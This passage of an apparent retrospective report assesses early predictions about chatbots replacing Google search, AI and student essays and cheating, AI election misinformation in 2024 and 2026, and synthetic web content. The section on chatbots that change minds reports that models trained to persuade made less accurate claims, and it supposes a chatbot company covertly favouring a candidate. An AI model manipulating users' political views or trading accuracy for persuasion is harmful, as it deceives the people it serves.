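| seoClarity, cited in November 2026 | Not stated | 7.5% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | "Search-like" | About 20% |

The figure for Fishkin is ChatGPT's share divided by Google's. Ehsan reports the other outside estimates, which come from Ahrefs and seoClarity, two companies that sell tools for getting websites noticed in search results. The 18% is 2.5 billion ChatGPT requests a day divided by 13.7 billion Google searches. It includes requests for computer code and essays, so the lower figure from Ahrefs is a better comparison.

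Even if ChatGPT handled 20% as many searches as Google, Google would have lost at most 17% of its searches to ChatGPT. If all 20 of ChatGPT's searches would otherwise have gone to Google, Google would have had 120 instead of 100, a loss of one sixth. The real loss is probably smaller, because some people ask a chatbot things they would never have typed into a search engine. The Independent on Saturday (2025) cited rough analyses in which people were using both Google and ChatGPT more, and observed that we often misjudge how fast a new technology replaces an old habit.

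OpenAI's share of revenue is far smaller than its share of searches. Fry said its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $1 billion. Google's search revenue is running at an annual rate of about $253 billion, roughly 250 times as much.

### AI answers above the links

Buchheit's description of the new search engine was largely accurate. Google now puts an "AI Overview", a written summary of what it has found, above the links on many results pages. It also offers AI Mode, which EMARKETER describes as a chatbot-style conversation without the standard list of links. In both, a language model writes an answer from material a search engine retrieved, as Buchheit and Ng described.

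Buchheit was right about the direction in which the results page would change, but the change took longer than he expected, and AI hasn't eliminated the page. Fortune (2025) reports a Pew Research Center study in which only 18% of Google searches produced an AI summary in March 2025, after Buchheit's two years had passed.

The summaries matter to publishers because a reader who has the answer may not visit the site it came from. In the Pew study, people closed the results page without following a link just over a quarter of the time when it had a summary, and 16% of the time when it didn't. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they led people to leave without clicking in about 2% of Google searches that month. They may not have caused all of it, because Google tends to show summaries for questions with a short answer, and people might have left those pages without clicking anyway.

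That 2% doesn't measure how many visits publishers lost. Someone who stays on Google may search again instead of following a link, and Google has expanded its AI features since March 2025. People who run websites told the Independent on Saturday's columnist that they expected fewer visitors from search links and more from chatbots, and some were changing how they attract readers. Pichai's query figures don't show whether publishers lost visits either, because Alphabet didn't release data on visits to outside sites with them. If searches rose by 10% while visits per search fell by 15%, publishers would still lose 6.5% of their visits from Google.

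### Why Google could adapt

Buchheit was partly right about advertising. Philipp Schindler, Alphabet's chief business officer, acknowledged in October 2026 that Google earns less from a query in AI Mode than from an ordinary search, and that this was one reason revenue growth had slowed. Growth in search revenue fell from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and then to 12%. Growth in ad clicks also slowed over the year, even though queries were growing faster. Schindler named currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending as other causes of the slower revenue growth, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026).

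Schindler's defence was that most AI Mode queries are extra, meaning people wouldn't otherwise have made them. Google could still lose revenue if an AI Mode query earns less than an ordinary search. Suppose an ordinary search earns 10 cents and an AI Mode query earns 4 cents. If 20 out of 30 AI Mode queries are extra, Google gains $1.20 and loses $1.00 from the ten ordinary searches they replaced. If only 16 are extra, which is still a majority, it gains $1.20 and loses $1.40. Google hasn't said how much less an AI Mode query earns or exactly what share of them are extra.

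Some advertisers are spending less on Google Search. *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times example of a marketer who had cut one client's search advertising from $2,000 a month to $500. It also notes that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. The main cause was that revenue from Google's cloud computing business had doubled. Search revenue still rose by almost $7 billion compared with the same quarter of 2025.

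Google has adopted AI widely, and the most valuable part of its business is still growing. Buchheit's claim that it couldn't do both has been wrong so far. His claim would look more accurate if AI Mode replaced many more ordinary searches and continued to earn less per query.

Buchheit's comparison with the yellow pages overlooked that Google, unlike the publishers of printed directories, already owned the search engine his imagined AI would need to find its answers. OpenAI probably relies heavily on Bing for this, according to 凤凰网. Google also had the browser, phones and advertisers on Ng's list, and it could introduce AI answers gradually while the old results page kept making money.

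These advantages gave Google time to recover from its misjudgement. Nick Fox, a Google executive, said in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026) that he had been surprised by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was in 2022, and that people embraced it anyway. He still didn't think Google should have rushed out a rival.

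## The end of the school and college essay

Teachers, unlike Google, had to deal with chatbots almost at once. Within ten days of ChatGPT's release, *The Atlantic* published two articles about how it would affect student writing, one headlined "The College Essay Is Dead". Four years later, most students use chatbots for schoolwork, but schools and universities still set essays. An essay written at home is now much weaker evidence of what a student can do.

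### Two predictions from December 2022

On 6 December, Marche (2022) wrote in *The College Essay Is Dead* that the tradition of teaching through essays was "about to be disrupted from the ground up". His main evidence was an essay that Mike Sharples, a British professor, had produced with GPT-3. Sharples considered it graduate-level. Marche leaned towards a B+ for the opening paragraph, which he thought read like filler, as most student essays do. He also described a student in New Zealand who had admitted using AI to write papers. The student argued that this didn't break the university's rule against getting somebody else to do the work, because a program isn't somebody. Marche also quoted Kevin Bryan, a professor at the University of Toronto, who went further, saying that teachers could no longer give take-home exams or homework.

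The article gives a timetable, though its headline has no date. Based on his experience of universities, Marche, a former Shakespeare professor, expected them to take ten years to face the change. Students would take two years to work out the technology, professors three more to notice, and administrators another five to decide what to do, "if anything". Those stages would end in December 2024, 2027 and 2032.

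Daniel Herman, who taught at a high school in Berkeley, California, spent a few days giving ChatGPT prompts and found its answers better than most of the writing an average teacher sees. In *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English*, Herman (2022) wrote that it "may signal the end of writing assignments altogether", and maybe the end of writing as a gatekeeper, a measure of intelligence and a teachable skill. He didn't say when this would happen. Other teachers were already planning to have students write by hand or in class, which Herman thought shortsighted because it avoided the question of whether the basics of writing were still worth teaching. According to Jacobs (2023), in *Let AI do it*, he moved his own classes from writing to reading the next autumn and predicted that future college students wouldn't need to write research papers.

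Both men had good evidence that a model could write a passable essay, and they inferred from it what would happen in schools. Whether that inference holds depends on why a teacher sets the essay. A chatbot's essay gives the student no practice in building an argument, so a teacher who sets essays for that purpose still has reason to do so. But an essay set for a grade is useful only when the teacher can be confident about who wrote it.

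### How many students use chatbots

Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, surveys about 1,000 undergraduates each year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share using generative AI for assessed work had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. The most common uses were explaining concepts, summarising articles and suggesting research ideas. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reported that the share was 94% by December 2025. Far fewer students put AI-generated text directly into their work, but that share had risen from 3% to 8% and then to 12%. Kortext, which sells study software to universities, sponsors the survey.

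American figures are lower and vary more. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 teenagers for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025 and found that 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares this with Pew's earlier figure of 26%, but the earlier question covered only ChatGPT. beSpacific's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork* shows that the share using ChatGPT for schoolwork had already doubled in a year. The table adds results from College Board's *New Research* (2025) and from a survey by the research organisation RAND, which MeriTalk reported.

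| Students and what they used | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US teenagers aged 13 to 17, ChatGPT for schoolwork | 2023 | 13% |
| The same | 2024 | 26% |
| US teenagers aged 13 to 17, any chatbot for schoolwork | Autumn 2025 | 54% |
| US high school students, generative AI for schoolwork | January 2025 | 79% |
| The same | May 2025 | 84% |
| US students from middle school to college, AI for homework | May 2025 | 48% |
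| The same | December 2025 | 62% |
| British undergraduates, generative AI for assessed work | 2024 survey | 53% |
| The same | 2025 survey | 88% |
| The same | December 2025 | 94% |

Two surveys of students' AI use from May 2025 differ by 36 points. RAND included younger pupils and asked about homework, which may explain some of the gap. Nearly all British undergraduates use AI, but in Pew's survey 45% of American teenagers hadn't used a chatbot for schoolwork, and only 10% used one for all or most of it.

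These figures don't show how many students have AI do their work for them. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 63% told the nonprofit Common Sense Media that they had got an answer from it, and 77% said they had used it for help without getting an answer. Many did both, so it is hard to divide students into honest users and cheats.

### Why reported cheating barely moved

Denise Pope, an education researcher at Stanford University, co-founded Challenge Success, a nonprofit that has surveyed American high school students for more than 15 years. Its anonymous surveys ask students about particular acts, such as copying something word for word or looking at another student's test, rather than whether they cheat. Long before ChatGPT, 60 to 70% of students reported at least one such act in the previous month. *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023) reported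 that this share had stayed about the same or fallen slightly by 2023. Pope had expected higher numbers, she said in Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024).

In 2023 it was too early to tell. The same article cites a Pew survey from that autumn in which nearly a third of teenagers had never heard of ChatGPT and another 44% had heard only a little. Pope's colleague Victor Lee warned at the time that the result might change as students got used to the technology.

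Cheating has changed only slightly so far. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compared surveys from three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release and found overall cheating relatively stable. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 4,354 students at six schools, a year and a half after the release. The most recent figures, in Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026), run to autumn 2025. Compared with early 2024, students reported slightly more unauthorised use of AI, less working together on tasks they were supposed to do alone, and a little less copying of each other's homework. Some of them may have turned to a chatbot for help they used to get from a classmate.

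The 60 to 70% figure would miss such a change. A student who used to copy a friend's homework once a month, and now has a chatbot do it every night, counts as one cheating student in both years. Students may also not report something they consider allowed. Most of those in the three-school study thought it wrong to have a chatbot write a whole paper, but many accepted using one to get started. Students' impressions of their peers are less reassuring, with 59% of those in Pew's survey saying that students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often.

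Records of student activity, which don't depend on honest answers, show a much larger change. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics program owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, where several of them work. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds, with graph problems, which require reading and moving a graph on the screen and are much harder to give to a chatbot. If students had only become quicker or lazier, the time they spent on both should have fallen.

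Only the time students spent on word problems fell. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, it dropped by 31% among high school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle school students, relative to graph problems. It did not detectably change among ten-year-olds, who probably have less freedom to use chatbots. The same pattern appeared in college placement tests that students took unsupervised, but not in supervised ones. These were mathematics exercises, and many of the students may not have thought of what they did as cheating. Still, a change this large makes the stable survey answers poor evidence that little had happened.

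### What an essay still proves

The placement tests also show how much a result can depend on supervision. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. If students had previously got 70% of word problems right in both settings, those changes would take them to about 64% with supervision and 81% without it. Someone who saw only the unsupervised scores would conclude that students had improved when they had got worse. The size of the supervised decline is uncertain because the estimate rests on only 6,698 answers, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

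A teacher marking an essay has a harder problem, since there may be no supervised score to compare it with. If 12% of students in a class of 50 paste in AI text, six essays contain it, and the teacher doesn't know which six. Lee told Spector that studies had found detection software highly unreliable, and some of the British undergraduates were anxious about false accusations. The essay therefore loses value as proof even for the 44 students who wrote their own.

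In the British survey, 65% of students said assessment had changed significantly because of AI. Some teachers have gone back to handwritten and oral exams, the solution Herman dismissed, while other courses now encourage or require students to use AI. The survey figure doesn't distinguish between these changes. Teachers can be more confident about who did the work in an exam, but exams can't easily test whether a student can research a subject for a month and revise an argument, which is much of the reason for setting a long essay.

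Marche's timetable was right about students, most of whom had worked out the technology within two years. But he expected everyone else to react more slowly than they did, which is an unusual error in a prediction of upheaval. Herman noticed the problem within days, and most British students saw significant changes in assessment two years before Marche expected professors to have recognised it. The headline is too vague to score. It is wrong if "dead" means that teachers have stopped setting essays, but close to the truth if it means that unsupervised essays no longer prove a student's own ability.

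Herman's claim about the end of writing assignments has not come true, though he gave no date, so it can't strictly be proved wrong. His doubts about writing as a gatekeeper and a measure of intelligence have held up better. The Stanford surveys are weak evidence for or against either man, because neither predicted how many students would cheat. Their argument required only that a student could submit a machine's essay and that a teacher couldn't tell. Sarat (2026) also points out, in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*, that the problem is much older than ChatGPT.

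### Gates and the AI tutor

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a more hopeful prediction at an education technology conference in San Diego in April 2023. The Core and Futurism both quote him as saying that AI would "come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing" over the next 18 months, and would then help with mathematics. GeekWire, however, quotes him expecting progress in mathematics within the same 18 months. CNBC's report, part of which Ravitch (2023) reproduced, went further than Gates did, saying that chatbots were on track to help children learn to read and improve their writing within 18 months. According to GeekWire, when Gates mentioned reading, he meant AI as a reading and research assistant.

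Gates's most famous line was that AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could". In the transcript he published, he says this just after admitting that "we don't yet have the personal tutor", and he gives no deadline. Headlines that say he predicted it within 18 months are wrong.

The part of Gates's prediction about feedback on writing came true by its October 2024 deadline, but it was easy to meet because ChatGPT could already comment on a draft when he spoke. Pew found that by autumn 2025, 35% of American teenagers had used a chatbot to edit something they had written. That figure doesn't measure how many schools use chatbots as teacher's aides, which is different from students asking for corrections at home.

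Gates also said that if schools fully adopted the tools then available, mathematics scores would rise by more than they had in the previous 20 years. Schools never did, so the claim can't be tested. A one-semester experiment with about 1,000 students by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, summarised by Rismanchian and colleagues, shows why access to a chatbot might not be enough. Students who could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics did 48% better on the practice problems than those who practised without it, but scored 17% lower on a later exam where no one could use it. A second version of the tool, designed to give hints instead of answers, largely avoided this loss. The harm therefore seems to come from giving students the answers, which a general chatbot will usually do when asked.

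A larger study of more than 26,000 Chinese high school students found a similar pattern. AI raised their homework scores by 18% but lowered their exam results by 20%, according to Rogelberg (2026). A teacher who saw only the homework would have concluded that AI was helping. In RAND's December 2025 survey, 67% of students said that using AI more for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up more than ten percentage points from ten months earlier.

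Gates cautioned at the conference that people constantly overestimate what technology can do for education, and said his foundation had found it harder to improve schools on a large scale than to improve global health. *Bill Gates Tells Oprah About Edtech's Past, Not Its Future* (Meyer, 2024) quotes him making similar promises for "personalized learning" in 2012 and "adaptive learning software" in 2013. In 2024, the year his 18 months ended, Gates repeated the promise, telling Oprah Winfrey that AI software "should give us" the dream of a tutor who is always available and understands how to motivate a student.

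## Misinformation in the 2024 elections and on the web

In 2023 many technologists feared that voters would soon struggle to tell real material from deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings, images or videos of a real person saying or doing something that did not happen. More than 60 countries voted in 2024. Deepfakes appeared in many of the campaigns, but they made up a small part of the false information that fact-checkers found, and nobody has shown that they changed a national result. A few researchers had forecast this in 2023 and explained why.

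### The warnings

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman about language models that could predict public opinion and help organisations change how people vote. Altman replied that this was "one of my areas of greatest concern" (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*). He was concerned because an election was coming the next year and the models were getting better, according to CNN (2023).

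Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a more definite prediction that the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess" because social media companies weren't protecting people from false AI content, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*. Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023) quotes him predicting that every side and every politician would use generative AI "to do harm to their opponents". In September 2023, Schroeder and Winters' *Generative AI and Elections* expected AI to leave voters "flooded with information and unable to sort out what is real".

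In December 2023, the investor Vinod Khosla gave a 95% chance that generative AI would be influential in the US election, according to *An army of 100 million bots and deepfakes* (Oreskovic, 2023). He also said he would be surprised if there weren't "100 million or more bots" talking to voters one-on-one and trying to persuade them. The same month, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press, in a report published by Fortune (2023), that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation". He added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong.

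These statements are hard to score. Altman expressed a concern rather than a prediction. Khosla gave a 95% probability that AI would be influential, which would get a Brier score of about 0.90 if it wasn't. But he didn't define influence, and under a loose definition a single robocall that made the news might count. His prediction about bots is easier to check, because an operation that talked to every voter would be hard to miss, and no one has reported one. Etzioni didn't say how much misinformation would count as a tsunami, though he was open about how little evidence he had.

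The most quoted warning came in January 2024, slightly after the early predictions. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) reported that misinformation and disinformation ranked first among global risks for the next two years and "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". According to IISD, the ranking came from a survey in which 1,490 experts rated how severe each risk would be.

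The top category covered false information of every kind, though many people took the ranking as a forecast about AI. The separate category for adverse outcomes of AI came only 29th over the same two years. The ranking also measured severity rather than probability, so an expert could rate misinformation as the most severe risk while thinking the elections would probably go smoothly.

### Two reasons to expect little harm

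In a June 2023 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan disagreed with the warnings. A false story has no effect until people see it, so someone has to make it and then get it into other people's social media feeds. Generative AI makes the story cheaper to produce, but distributing it costs far more, and they argued that AI does not reduce that cost.

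In an invented example, a group spends $500 on a fake video and $20,000 on getting people to watch it. If AI makes the video free, the group's total costs fall by only 2.4%. Even before AI, faking a picture was cheap for anyone who could use Photoshop or pay someone who could.

Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of an AI-generated image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. The fake was poor, with fence bars that blurred into each other, yet it caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. They attributed this to the account that posted it, which had a blue check on Twitter and looked like a news organisation. Several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers then shared the image. An old photograph of a real bombing could have had the same effect.

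They had no doubt that campaigns would use many more deepfakes in 2024, and they thought that if these reached voters, one major reason would be that social media companies had weakened their rules. AI can also lower some of the costs of distribution, which qualifies their argument. The Munich Security Conference (2024) notes that AI-run networks of fake accounts are cheaper and harder to spot than older ones. Still, even a convincing fake account starts with no followers.

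Simon, Altay and Mercier made a different argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (October 2023). They reasoned that a larger supply of false stories increases consumption only if people can't already find enough. False stories were already plentiful and free, but the average internet user consumed very few. Most of the consumption came from a small group of very active users who, unlike most people, sought them out, often because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. AI would not increase people's desire for such stories or the time they had to read them, so the paper expected the extra supply to go mostly unread.

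They applied the same reasoning to quality. A more convincing fake makes little difference to people who never see it, and AI could improve reliable news too. They calculated that, because people see so much more reliable news, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation gained overall. For example, if someone reads 50 reliable articles for each misleading one, a 1% increase in reliable reading adds half an article, and misleading reading would have to rise by 50% to match it.

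On personalised messages, they pointed out that generative AI doesn't improve the systems that decide who sees which advertisement, and that targeted political advertising has mostly had small effects. They acknowledged that their evidence came mainly from rich democracies with competitive media. In a footnote, they set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them.

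If a group could afford to reach everyone, Kapoor and Narayanan's distribution bottleneck would no longer limit it, but Simon, Altay and Mercier would still expect it to persuade few people who didn't already agree.

Others expected something in between. In an analysis published before the 2024 elections, Brookings called many of the fears overblown but thought AI might still change the media in harmful ways. Lindsay and Dale (2024), who had both worked on technology for political campaigns, wrote in *5 Predictions About How AI Will (and Won't) Affect the 2024 U.S* that the worst fears would not come true that year.

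### Counting the fakes

Kapoor and Narayanan later tested their forecast against *WIRED* magazine's list of AI uses in elections around the world. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 entries. Some were parodies, and in another case a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. Of 22 campaign uses by candidates or their supporters, 19 seemed intended to improve campaign material, for instance by translating a speech.

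For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI, using actors or video editors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. This supports their view that fakes were already cheap to produce, although they made the estimates themselves and were judging their own forecast. The list also included only cases that journalists had noticed, so the even split between deceptive and harmless uses may not hold for AI content in general.

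Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked for viral AI fakes. They confirmed 16 cases during the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI and elections. The total depends on the method. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, identified 14 AI cases in France alone by going through 482 news articles, but it also counted uses such as parody and voter profiling.

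The Turing researchers found "far higher" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US presidential campaign than in the earlier elections, though they still called the level relatively moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin. The Brennan Center for Justice describes a widely circulated deepfake of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk shared on X, and another video that falsely accused her running mate, Tim Walz, of assault.

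The share of all false content that involved AI is a better guide to the importance of AI fakes than a raw count. The News Literacy Project, an American educational nonprofit, catalogued false claims about the presidential race and found that about 6% involved AI. The other figures in the table come from academic researchers in India and Bangladesh, Meta, and the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts. Simon and Altay collected all of these figures in their review.

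| Where | What was counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | False claims about the presidential election | About 6% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| Worldwide | Misinformation fact-checked on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts' work | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

In the News Literacy Project's collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election, fakes made without AI were seven times as common as those made with it. Some fakes needed only simple edits. Someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his own defeat. PolitiFact found that AI did not drive the false story about immigrants eating pets, one of the most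 prominent falsehoods of the US campaign.

The News Literacy Project left out false claims that the candidates made themselves. Those claims seldom depend on AI, so including them would probably have made AI's share of the American misinformation even lower.

### What the counts leave out

All these figures cover only fakes that somebody noticed, and AI-written text is especially hard to recognise. The Atlantic Council (2024) judged that there were "almost certainly yet undiscovered operations" by Russia or other states. But the number of undetected fakes would have to be very large for AI to account for most false claims. If the News Literacy Project had missed half of all the AI fakes, AI's true share of false claims would be around 11 or 12%.

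Private messages are another gap in the evidence. People in many countries, and in some American immigrant communities, share political news in WhatsApp or WeChat groups that outsiders can't see. The Indian study is valuable because it examined 2 million WhatsApp messages. Its result of about 1% does not suggest that AI fakes were much more common in private than in public, though it covers only one app in one country.

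Every item also counts equally in these tallies, however many people saw it. One deepfake that a celebrity shares with tens of millions of followers can matter more than a hundred that nobody opens. A list of fakes also leaves out the "liar's dividend", researchers' term for the benefit a politician gets from dismissing a real recording as fake. According to the Munich Security Conference, an Indian candidate did this with an audio clip that independent fact-checkers found to be authentic.

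None of these figures measures votes. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, the results would have differed noticeably from the polls. This rules out a large effect, but polls often miss by a couple of percentage points, so the comparison would not reveal an effect of half a point, which could still decide a close race.

Slovakia's September 2023 election comes closest to being a case of a deepfake changing the result. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread online in which the leader of a liberal, pro-European party seemed to discuss rigging the election. The party unexpectedly lost. Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake, but nobody can say how the party would have done without the recording. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which probably explains both the result and why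 people were so ready to believe the recording.

Research on ordinary campaigning gives reason to doubt that the effects were large. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 49 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. Deepfakes may be more shocking than advertisements, but they also have to overcome voters' existing loyalties.

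### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

Those who gave the warnings could argue that people acted on them. The Munich Security Conference lists new laws and company policies first among its four explanations for the quiet year. Several American states restricted political deepfakes, and in February 2024 major technology companies signed an agreement to combat deceptive AI content in elections. Google and OpenAI also stopped their chatbots from answering many questions about the American election.

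The best evidence for this reply is a robocall in New Hampshire. In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters received a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the tactic. Fear of punishment is a plausible reason, since another call would have been easy to make.

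But other safeguards were getting weaker. Before the election, X, Meta and YouTube had together dropped 17 policies against hate and misinformation, according to a count by the advocacy group Free Press that Fortune cites. They had also laid off thousands of people, including content moderators. Schmidt had predicted a mess because social media companies were failing to act. The flood of AI fakes didn't come, even though the companies still largely failed to act.

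Restrictions on the leading chatbots couldn't have stopped a determined group. Reid Hoffman pointed out in December 2023 that Russian operatives could run freely available models, which don't have to mark their output as AI-generated.

Precautions probably prevented some harm, but they don't seem to be the main reason there was so little. As with the millennium bug, one way to check is to look at places the precautions didn't reach. European and American laws did not apply to campaigners in India or Bangladesh, yet AI's share of the false content there was also only 1 or 2%. This comparison is imperfect because the technology companies' own safeguards covered those countries too. In evidence to the British Parliament, The Alan Turing Institute gave two other explanations: there was little AI content compared with false statements by influencers and politicians, and the people who saw deepfakes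 often already agreed with them. Both are close to what the sceptics had forecast.

### Chatbots that change minds

Several experiments have found that a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's political views. Simon, Altay and Mercier had mentioned this possibility only in a footnote, but it now looks more serious.

By mid-2025, Simon and Altay could cite studies in which talking to a language model had weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, eased worries about a vaccine or reduced prejudice against immigrants. They also saw some reasons not to worry. In the conspiracy study, the model reduced belief in false conspiracies but not in a real one, the CIA's secret MK Ultra program, which suggests that it persuaded people mainly by giving them accurate information. The models also weren't clearly more persuasive than campaigners' best existing messages.

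Two larger studies appeared in December 2025. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 election in which more than 2,000 Americans each talked with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements.

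*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, while tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These results support the sceptics' doubts about personalised messages but weaken their hope that a model must be accurate to persuade people.

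Participants in such experiments have agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for money. A campaign must first persuade voters to talk to its chatbot. If one voter in 100 agreed, and the conversation changed the vote of one in 20 of those, it would change 2,500 votes in a state with 5 million voters, which would matter only in an extremely close race. Khosla was right that a chatbot can persuade people one-on-one, but he assumed that it could easily get their attention.

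A company that runs a popular chatbot, such as OpenAI, already has that attention, so it would not face Kapoor and Narayanan's bottleneck if it wanted to favour a candidate. Simon and Altay accept that a company might do this, but they expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and that the backlash would be severe. In a survey they cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information. That share will probably grow, which makes this a more serious risk for future elections than it was in 2024.

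### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more openly in the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reports a count in which spending on these ads was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The ratio is so high mostly because the count found so little spending on such ads in 2024, less than about $62,000. Campaigns and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the whole 2024 election cycle, so $187 million would be a little over 1% of that.

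By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose this, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Some campaigns only generated a background scene instead of buying stock footage, so undisclosed use isn't always deceptive. But one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the candidate never gave.

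The spending fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. AI can produce a video for almost nothing, but campaigns still paid $187 million to show these videos to voters. The midterms also suggest that part of the calm in 2024 was temporary. The Munich Security Conference partly attributed it to American campaigners avoiding generative AI for fear of damaging their reputations, and many of them have evidently lost that fear.

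Schmidt was early when he said that politicians would use generative AI to harm their opponents, although "every politician" is still an exaggeration. The claim that AI would wreck the 2024 elections was wrong. Heavy spending on advertisements two years later doesn't make that claim right, because the amount spent on an advertisement is poor evidence that it changed anyone's vote.

AI fakes may do more damage outside election campaigns. In February 2026 the Turing researchers urged the British government to prepare for AI disinformation after terrorist attacks and other emergencies (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). The institute found AI-driven information threats in at least 15 major crises (Poland Insight, *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). Simon and Altay had allowed that AI content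 could have a stronger effect where little other information is available. Information is much scarcer in the first hours after an attack than in the last weeks of a campaign, when voters have already heard a lot about the candidates.

### Ninety per cent of the web

In *Facing Reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes, the European police agency Europol wrote that experts estimated that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. The report's source was Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes*. The book's figure seems to have been an industry estimate about video, which Europol's wording extended to all online content.

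The press then made the prediction sound more certain. In September 2022 Futurism reported in a headline that 90% of online content "will be" AI-generated by 2026, dropping Europol's "as much as" and "may". In January 2023 Schick told Yahoo Finance that the share might reach 90% by 2025. Readers who saw the number in several places could easily have thought that several experts had calculated it independently.

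"Online content" could mean everything on the internet, everything new, or what people look at. Two search marketing companies have measured new web pages. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (Graphite, 2025) used a detection program on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. The share the program classed as mostly AI-written reached about half in late 2024 and then levelled off. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Ahrefs, 2025) examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. Nearly three quarters contained some AI-written text, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written.

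Detection programs make mistakes, and these figures are more than a year old and cover only text. But they show a very large change in less than three years, and a 2022 prediction that AI would write half of all new articles by 2025 would have been impressively accurate. The 90% figure was still too high. If it means everything online, it would require nine synthetic items for every one that people have ever put on the internet.

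Graphite also found that only about 14% of the articles in Google's search results were AI-written. AI had greatly increased the number of articles on the web, but most of the new ones weren't reaching readers through search.

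## Productivity and economic growth

In 2023 several groups of economists expected language models to raise the output of whole economies by making office work more efficient. Most of their forecasts run into the 2030s, so it is too early to judge them. In most trials people did single tasks faster with a model's help, sometimes much faster, but in late 2026 economists still disagreed about whether any of that gain was visible in national statistics.

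### The forecasts of 2023

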